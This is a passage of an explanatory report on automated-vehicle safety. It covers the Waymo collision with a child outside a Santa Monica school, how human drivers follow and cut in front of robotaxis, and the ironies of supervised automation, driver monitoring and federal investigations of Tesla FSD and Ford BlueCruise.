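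The model by Dang and colleagues from the previous section, which treats pedestrians as imperfectly rational, is designed to do this. The simplest version of the car treats a pedestrian as a stationary obstacle. More sophisticated versions assume that she reasons about the car, and that she expects the car to reason about her, up to a chosen depth. At each step the software revises its estimate of how deeply she reasons and how consistently she picks the better option. This should help with somebody who dithers, but an encounter lasts only a few seconds, so the software gets little data before it has to act.

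Some clues to what people will do come from the scene rather than from anyone's path. On 17 January 2026 a Zoox car hit a door that the driver of a parked vehicle was opening. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that a careful driver who had just watched somebody park would expect the door to open and would slow down or keep left. In October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed a cat that had been under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to coax the cat out. Critics said a human driver would have realised that something was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The software needed to infer why the woman was crouching there, and predicting where she would walk next would not have helped.

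### The collision in Santa Monica

The best-documented case of a hidden pedestrian happened at about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026 outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera.

A Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. With no one aboard, it turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one on the kerb side, went round its front and hurried into the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She was crossing from its left and had almost got past it.

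She fell, then walked to the far kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This response was much better than Cruise's in 2023, because the car stayed put until a person had dealt with the situation. But staying put can also do harm. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that in November 2025 a Waymo in Arizona stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car.

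Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. The NTSB gives the same initial speed but no impact speed, so both impact speeds come only from Waymo so far.

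The model describes a sober driver who is always watching the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) bases its response times on human drivers who were watching the road, and uses shorter times when a danger develops abruptly. If both the modelled driver and the Waymo car brake at 8 metres per second squared, the driver who hits her at 14 mph instead of 6 has braked over a distance about 2 metres shorter. At 17 mph, a car covers 2 metres in 0.26 seconds, so Waymo set its car a demanding standard by comparing it with a human who responds only about a quarter of a second later.

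### Would a careful driver have stopped?

The table gives stopping distances, assuming the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the computer takes 0.2 seconds to respond and an ordinary driver takes 1 second.

| Speed | Braking alone | Computer, total | Ordinary driver, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.2 m | 2.1 m | 5.7 m |
| 15 mph | 2.8 m | 4.2 m | 9.5 m |
| 17 mph | 3.6 m | 5.1 m | 11.2 m |
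| 25 mph | 7.8 m | 10.0 m | 19.0 m |

On these assumptions, the car travelled about 4.7 metres after the girl came into view as it slowed from 17 mph to 6. It needed 5.1 metres to stop, less than half a metre more. At 15 mph it would have stopped in time. Assuming gentler braking or a slower response changes the distances but not this result.

The 15 mph limit in front of the school ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point where the car hit her. The limit there was 25 mph, so the car was driving well below it. The car could have kept to 15 mph in the slower zone and then accelerated gently to 17, but the NTSB does not give its speed in that zone.

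Koopman objects that Waymo's comparison starts too late, because the model covers only how a driver reacts once the child is visible, not whether the driver should already have been going more slowly. Children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and he considers a child emerging from between cars ordinary at that time of day. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports his comparison with human drivers, in which young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have better safety records. He thinks a careful driver would have adjusted to the school drop-off or taken another route.

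The distances support him, with one qualification. Waymo's imaginary human driver would have stopped more than a metre short of the girl from 10 mph, and would have avoided hitting her from any speed below about 12 mph. But an ordinary driver who was travelling at 10 mph and took a full second to respond would have hit the girl at about 9 mph, which is faster than the Waymo hit her. Driving slowly helps an ordinary driver only if they are also ready to brake, as someone who expects children presumably would be.

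Koopman wrote before the NTSB published its account, when NHTSA had described the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign instead. This weakens his argument slightly, because waiting traffic is less of a warning than double-parked cars. But parents do let children out of cars queuing near a school, and the Waymo had just dropped somebody off there.

Riggs, the San Francisco professor who commented on the blackout, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. He is probably right that many human drivers would have done more harm. According to the table, an ordinary driver going at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl before touching the brake. It is still unclear whether a careful driver would have done better than the Waymo, and that is the comparison that matters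 if a company claims its car did everything it could.

Waymo has itself argued that anticipation matters. Its *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) reports that the company's software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions in a set of simulations without urgent manoeuvres, for example by slowing early for a turning vehicle. Near a school, the same approach would add little delay, since passing a 100-metre line of cars at 10 mph instead of 17 takes an extra 9 seconds.

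NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, what the car did after the impact, how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, and whether they obey speed limits there. The agency's questions, reprinted in Waymo's reply, include how the company maps school zones and whether its approach varies by location. On 9 November, The Straits Times mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

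Missy Cummings wants Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she disappeared behind the Suburban, according to Axios. If the car's cameras recorded her getting out and walking towards the gap, the software failed to use a specific warning. If she first became visible as she ran out, the only warnings were the school, the queue of cars and the time of day.

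## How do human drivers change when they share the road, or the car, with automation?

Human drivers seem to leave driverless cars slightly less room than they leave each other, but there is no sign so far that they hit driverless cars more often. The evidence of change is stronger for drivers supervising their own car's automation, who tend to pay less attention as the need to step in becomes rarer.

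### Collisions from behind

Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes, serious enough to report to the police, in which another vehicle rear-ended a driverless Waymo. That is 0.26 per million miles, 40% lower than the rate of 0.43 for cars driven by people. With only 13 crashes, the true difference could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. The Waymos rear-ended another car only twice, 91% less often than human drivers did.

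Driverless cars nevertheless have a reputation for getting hit from behind, because such crashes make up a large share of the few they have. In this study, rear-end hits account for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes. The reputation dates from the years of testing with safety drivers. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found that 62% of 168 crashes in California between 2015 and 2019 were rear-end collisions. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) put the share at 59% when the software was driving and 40% when a person was. A share can rise because other kinds of crash become rarer, so these figures don't show that people hit these cars more often.

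Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at all US operators, including those that don't publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the figure is about one in seven, though it is based on very few crashes. The ratio alone can't show whether driverless cars hit others less or get hit more. The rates per mile from Teoh and colleagues suggest that the difference comes almost entirely from hitting others less, at least for Waymo.

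### Braking, obedience or inattention?

One common explanation for why driverless cars are hit from behind is that they brake unexpectedly. Suppose a car follows another at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 15 metres behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the leader brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the follower has to brake at about 3.8 to avoid a collision. If the leader brakes at 5, the follower has to brake at 7.5, which is close to the limit of its tyres' grip. If the leader brakes at 3 but the follower's driver takes a second longer to react because she was looking at her phone, she has to brake at about 8. A report that a car was slowing when it was hit is therefore consistent with either harsh braking or an inattentive driver behind.

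Jang found that 52% of driverless cars hit from behind were standing still at the moment of impact, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. Jang concludes that the data show no sign of abrupt braking inflating the number of hits. This doesn't quite follow, because a car that brakes abruptly may well still be moving when the car behind hits it, and a larger share of the driverless cars were moving. The rate of hits per mile is better evidence, because people don't hit Waymos clearly more often than they hit each other, as they should if unexpected braking were a major cause.

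The effect of strict obedience to traffic rules on other drivers is harder to test. A car that stops completely at an empty junction may surprise a driver who expected it to roll through. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 15 of 16 rear-end events, two of which were simulated. In eight of them the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually. That suggests ordinary inattention, but a human driver might not have made the same stop, even a gradual one.

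The written accounts can't settle this either, because the operators write them. When Jang used a language model to code the accounts, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, apparently because its coding followed the operators' way of describing events. The operators' explanations for why a car braked deserve similar caution.

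Inattention by the driver behind probably explains why Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller for this type of crash than for most others. A driverless car can brake early and gently, but it can't make the driver behind pay attention. Human drivers have the same inattentive people behind them, so inattention explains many of the collisions but not any difference between Waymo cars and human drivers.

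In same-direction sideswipes, 65% of the driverless cars were standing still, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. Some of the driverless cars had presumably stopped to avoid a collision. Others may have been blocking part of a lane while drivers squeezed past, in which case their position would have contributed to the collision.

### Shorter gaps

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, studied how much room people leave when they change lanes in front of another vehicle. In 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars, they found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of a nearby human driver. Waymo first released this dataset in 2021, so the drivers encountered an older generation of its cars.

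| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9% | 14% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |
| How much faster it was than the car behind (median) | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If we picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one ahead of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time. Different speeds don't explain it, because the medians still differed at similar speeds (7.5 and 9.3 metres).

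It is less clear that these cut-ins were more dangerous. Alhuraish and colleagues describe drivers as approaching the Waymo at a higher closing speed, but their own definition implies that the car cutting in was usually faster than the Waymo behind it. In 91% of cases the gap was not closing. At the median speed difference, the gap grows by 1.9 metres in the first second, which makes up for nearly all of the missing two metres. The danger comes when the driver cuts in and then brakes. In one example the researchers replayed, the gap shrank to 5 metres and the Waymo came within 1.1 seconds of a collision. Waymo's 2020 report includes only one event in which its car rear-ended the vehicle ahead, a simulated collision after another driver cut in and braked at once, apparently out of hostility.

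Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be taking advantage of a car that won't accelerate or honk to keep them out, much as some pedestrians step in front of cars that always yield. Or they may have correctly judged that the car will react smoothly, so they need less room. The recordings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because both would produce the same gap.

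The researchers also cite a field experiment, an analysis of Waymo recordings and a test with an instrumented car, all of which found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Other results conflict with this. In a small field experiment published in 2020, Zhao and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the technology followed automated cars more closely, sceptics stayed further back, and some drove the same way behind both kinds of car.

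Drivers can follow closely and still rarely crash. In the earlier example, a driver who can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs a gap of only about 6 metres if she is certain that the leader will never brake harder than 3. If the leader might also brake at 7, she needs 22.5 metres. After a year of following robotaxis that brake gently, a driver may settle on roughly the shorter gap. If a child then runs out and the robotaxi brakes at 7, she hits it at a relative speed of about 9 metres per second (33 km/h). Short gaps would hardly affect crash records until such emergencies had accumulated.

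### Do people copy automated driving?

In a driving-simulator experiment published in 2014, Gouy and colleagues had people drive next to platoons of automated trucks. The drivers followed the car ahead of them more closely when the time gap between trucks was 0.3 seconds than when it was 1.4 seconds, and the drivers also spent more time less than a second behind that car. They had no automatic brakes or radio link to make such a short gap safe. If this carries over to real motorways, platoons that never fail could still make the traffic beside them more dangerous.

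*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) points out that studies of human drivers around automated vehicles usually compare traffic with and without those vehicles, and rarely vary the share of automated vehicles. They also seldom separate a change in drivers' behaviour from a change in the vehicles they are following. People tend to follow trucks more closely than cars, perhaps because they can't see past them, so if a motorway gets more trucks, the average gap can shrink even though every driver follows cars and trucks as closely as before.

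Good habits could spread in the same way. For example, people who see robotaxis keep to the speed limit might start doing so themselves. The evidence for this is thin. Slower traffic alone would not show that drivers had learned from robotaxis, because a robotaxi on a single-lane street also forces everyone behind it to keep to the limit.

### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem of supervised automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft long before cars were automated. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. The operator also has to monitor the system for faults, although experiments had shown that people can keep watching for a rare event for only about half an hour. Because the system does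 the routine work, the operator loses the practice that would help in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training.

Consider a hypothetical car that needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles. If the driver misses 1 in 10 of these interventions, the car and driver together fail once every 100,000 miles. Suppose the company then improves the system tenfold, so that it needs the driver only once every 100,000 miles. If the driver stayed as alert as before, they would fail once every million miles. But someone who drives 12,000 miles a year now has to intervene only about once every eight years. If that driver comes to miss half of the interventions, they fail once every 200,000 miles, so the tenfold improvement in the system only halves the failure rate.

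| Miles between rescues | Rescues missed | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |

The last row shows that a better system can lead to more failures. With a very attentive driver, who misses only 1 rescue in 100, the original car fails once in a million miles. If the improved system makes her so inattentive that she misses half, the car fails five times as often, or once every 200,000 miles. For comparison, the human crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' study works out at one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles.

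Drivers can also step in when they shouldn't. If the supervisor of the improved system misses half the rescues and causes one crash every 200,000 miles by wrongly overriding it, the total is one failure every 100,000 miles, the same as with no supervisor.

The example leaves out how the system can help the driver. It may brake for a car that she overlooked, and the two can be safer together than either alone if they make different mistakes. This is the best argument for supervised automation, and it has clearly held up for automatic emergency braking. But emergency braking leaves the person driving, so it doesn't create the problem that Bainbridge described. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, reported little evidence that systems that also steer and keep their distance from the car ahead prevent additional crashes.

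### Taking over

Most research on taking over from automation predates 2025 and used simulators or older systems. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving on a motorway when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At the simulated 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. A review of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019) confirmed that people react faster when the situation is urgent, and found that those holding a phone or another device took longer.

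Drivers can also have their hands back on the wheel before they are driving well. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to get their steering fully steady again.

All of these experiments warned the driver. A level 3 system must also do so, and the UN rules for motorway systems normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over. With supervised automation, the driver has no such guarantee. She has to notice that the system has failed to detect a stopped lorry, and she may lose a second or two waiting to see whether it will brake. A test that measures response time from a warning therefore underestimates how long she needs.

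Drivers also pay less attention as they get used to automation. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent a month following 20 volunteers who were new to driving automation. Those with a Volvo that could steer itself in its lane were more than twice as likely to take their hands off the wheel or look at a phone at the end of the month as at the beginning. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

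### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. Older systems detect slight turns of the steering wheel, while newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car displays a message, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or disable automated steering for the rest of the trip.

Drivers learn what triggers a car's attention warnings. IIHS reported in 2024 that 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a total of about 12,000 miles received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within a few seconds, and very few warnings escalated. The warnings may have worked, or drivers may have learned to nudge the wheel and go back to what they were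 doing.

A camera check is harder to pass, but it measures where drivers look rather than whether they are paying attention. Suppose an alarm sounds when a driver looks away for 5 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a driver who always looks back after 4 seconds travels 120 metres at a time without looking at the road or triggering the alarm. It is also hard to tell from camera images whether a driver who is staring straight ahead is thinking about the traffic.

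In 2024 IIHS also rated the safeguards of 14 supervised systems, including how well they monitor the driver and how they escalate warnings. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Carmakers have updated many of these systems since, so the ratings describe them as they were in 2024.

Better monitoring could still help a great deal. In the invented example, cutting missed rescues from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4 would double the distance between failures to 400,000 miles, the same improvement as halving how often the system needs rescuing.

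### What investigators have found

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to an engineering analysis, often its last step before a recall. The investigation concerns how FSD handles sun glare, fog and dust. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. FSD relies on cameras and is supposed to detect when their view is poor and alert the driver. NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect the problem, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact.

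If an alert comes one second before a collision at 60 mph, the car is 27 metres from the point of impact and needs about 45 metres to stop, even if the driver brakes hard at once. She is then responsible for preventing a collision that she can no longer prevent. An attentive driver would have noticed the fog herself, but someone who has used FSD for months without trouble may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the system can cope.

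After the pedestrian's death, Tesla updated the software that detects poor visibility. Jalopnik reports that, according to further analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which the agency thinks may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can learn little about Tesla's side of the case because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page are blacked out or are Tesla's requests to black them out, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

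In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into FSD breaking traffic laws. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reprints a Xinhua news agency report from that month, cites 58 reports involving 14 crashes and 23 injured people, among 2.88 million cars. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Some owners complained that Tesla had not acknowledged or fixed the problem. Tesla had not commented at the time, but it released a software update that week. Fourteen crashes is a small number for nearly three million cars, but calculating a rate would require knowing how far the cars drove on FSD and how many crashes went unreported.

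A driver's account of what the car was doing isn't always reliable. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident, and the driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July on a fatal crash in which the system had been on but the driver had overridden it. Such a case belongs with the wrongful overrides in the invented example and shouldn't count as a software failure. It may still be a failure of the driver and software together if the driver was confused about who was in control.

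Ford is under investigation as well as Tesla. In January 2025 NHTSA began an engineering analysis of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system for motorways, covering about 129,000 cars. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Fords using it had hit stationary vehicles at night. Above 62 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary objects, because false detections would make the car brake unnecessarily. This protects drivers behind from unexpected braking, but it leaves the hardest case, a stationary object at high speed, to a supervising driver whose hands are off the wheel. Ford said it was cooperating with the agency.

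NHTSA closed its older investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It had linked the system to at least 13 fatal crashes and concluded that the checks on drivers were too weak for how much the system let them do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks, although it did not agree with the agency's analysis. Tesla also argues that cars using its automation crash far less often per mile than the average American car. That comparison is hard to interpret because Teslas are newer than average, people choose which roads to use the system on, and crashes that human drivers prevented count in the system's favour.

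### Do driving skills fade?

There is little direct evidence that supervised automation makes people worse drivers, because few people have used it heavily for long and nobody tests them regularly. Much of the worry rests on an analogy with aviation. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, even though they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

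If drivers are similar, they won't forget how to steer, but they may get worse at noticing that a junction looks wrong or that the car ahead is behaving oddly. The problem could be worse for drivers than for pilots, who have long training, regular simulator tests and usually minutes to deal with a problem, whereas drivers get no refresher training and often have only seconds. However, driving is simpler than flying an airliner.

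Studies of people who drive little come closer to direct evidence. Using Dutch survey data, Langford and colleagues (2006) found that people who drove less than 3,000 km a year had more crashes per kilometre than those who drove more, at every age. Lack of practice may be part of the reason, but people who drive little also do more of their driving in towns, where there are more crashes per kilometre, and some drive little because of poor health or eyesight. Someone who drives 12,000 miles (19,000 km) a year and leaves 90% of it to the car would drive only 1,900 km herself, well below the Dutch threshold. It is unknown whether she would become like those drivers, particularly since she would still be watching the road for some of the other 17,000 km.

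Researchers could find out by testing the same people before they buy such a car and every year afterwards. Novices deserve the closest attention, because someone who learns to drive with the automation on may never develop the skills that an older driver risks losing.

### While most drivers are still human

Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, or roughly one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States. Most drivers have never followed a driverless car or had a chance to adapt to one, but drivers in parts of San Francisco meet several a day.

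If 10% of cars were driverless and spread randomly through traffic, 81% of neighbouring pairs would be two human drivers, 9% a human behind a driverless car, 9% a driverless car behind a human, and 1% two driverless cars. If driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only a tenth as often as people do, in line with Waymo's record, total rear-end collisions would fall unless human drivers hit driverless cars at least about twice as often as they hit each other. The interval from Teoh and colleagues extends to only 3% above the human rate, well below that threshold.

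Those crashes happened before 2025, when few drivers had much experience around robotaxis. Drivers could follow robotaxis more closely as they get used to them, and a habit learned behind a Waymo may carry over to cars that brake differently. More drivers will also be supervising automation in their own cars. When a robotaxi brakes hard for a child, the car behind it may be steering itself while its driver looks at a phone. That driver probably won't react in time, so the outcome will depend on whether the car's software detects the robotaxi slowing down.
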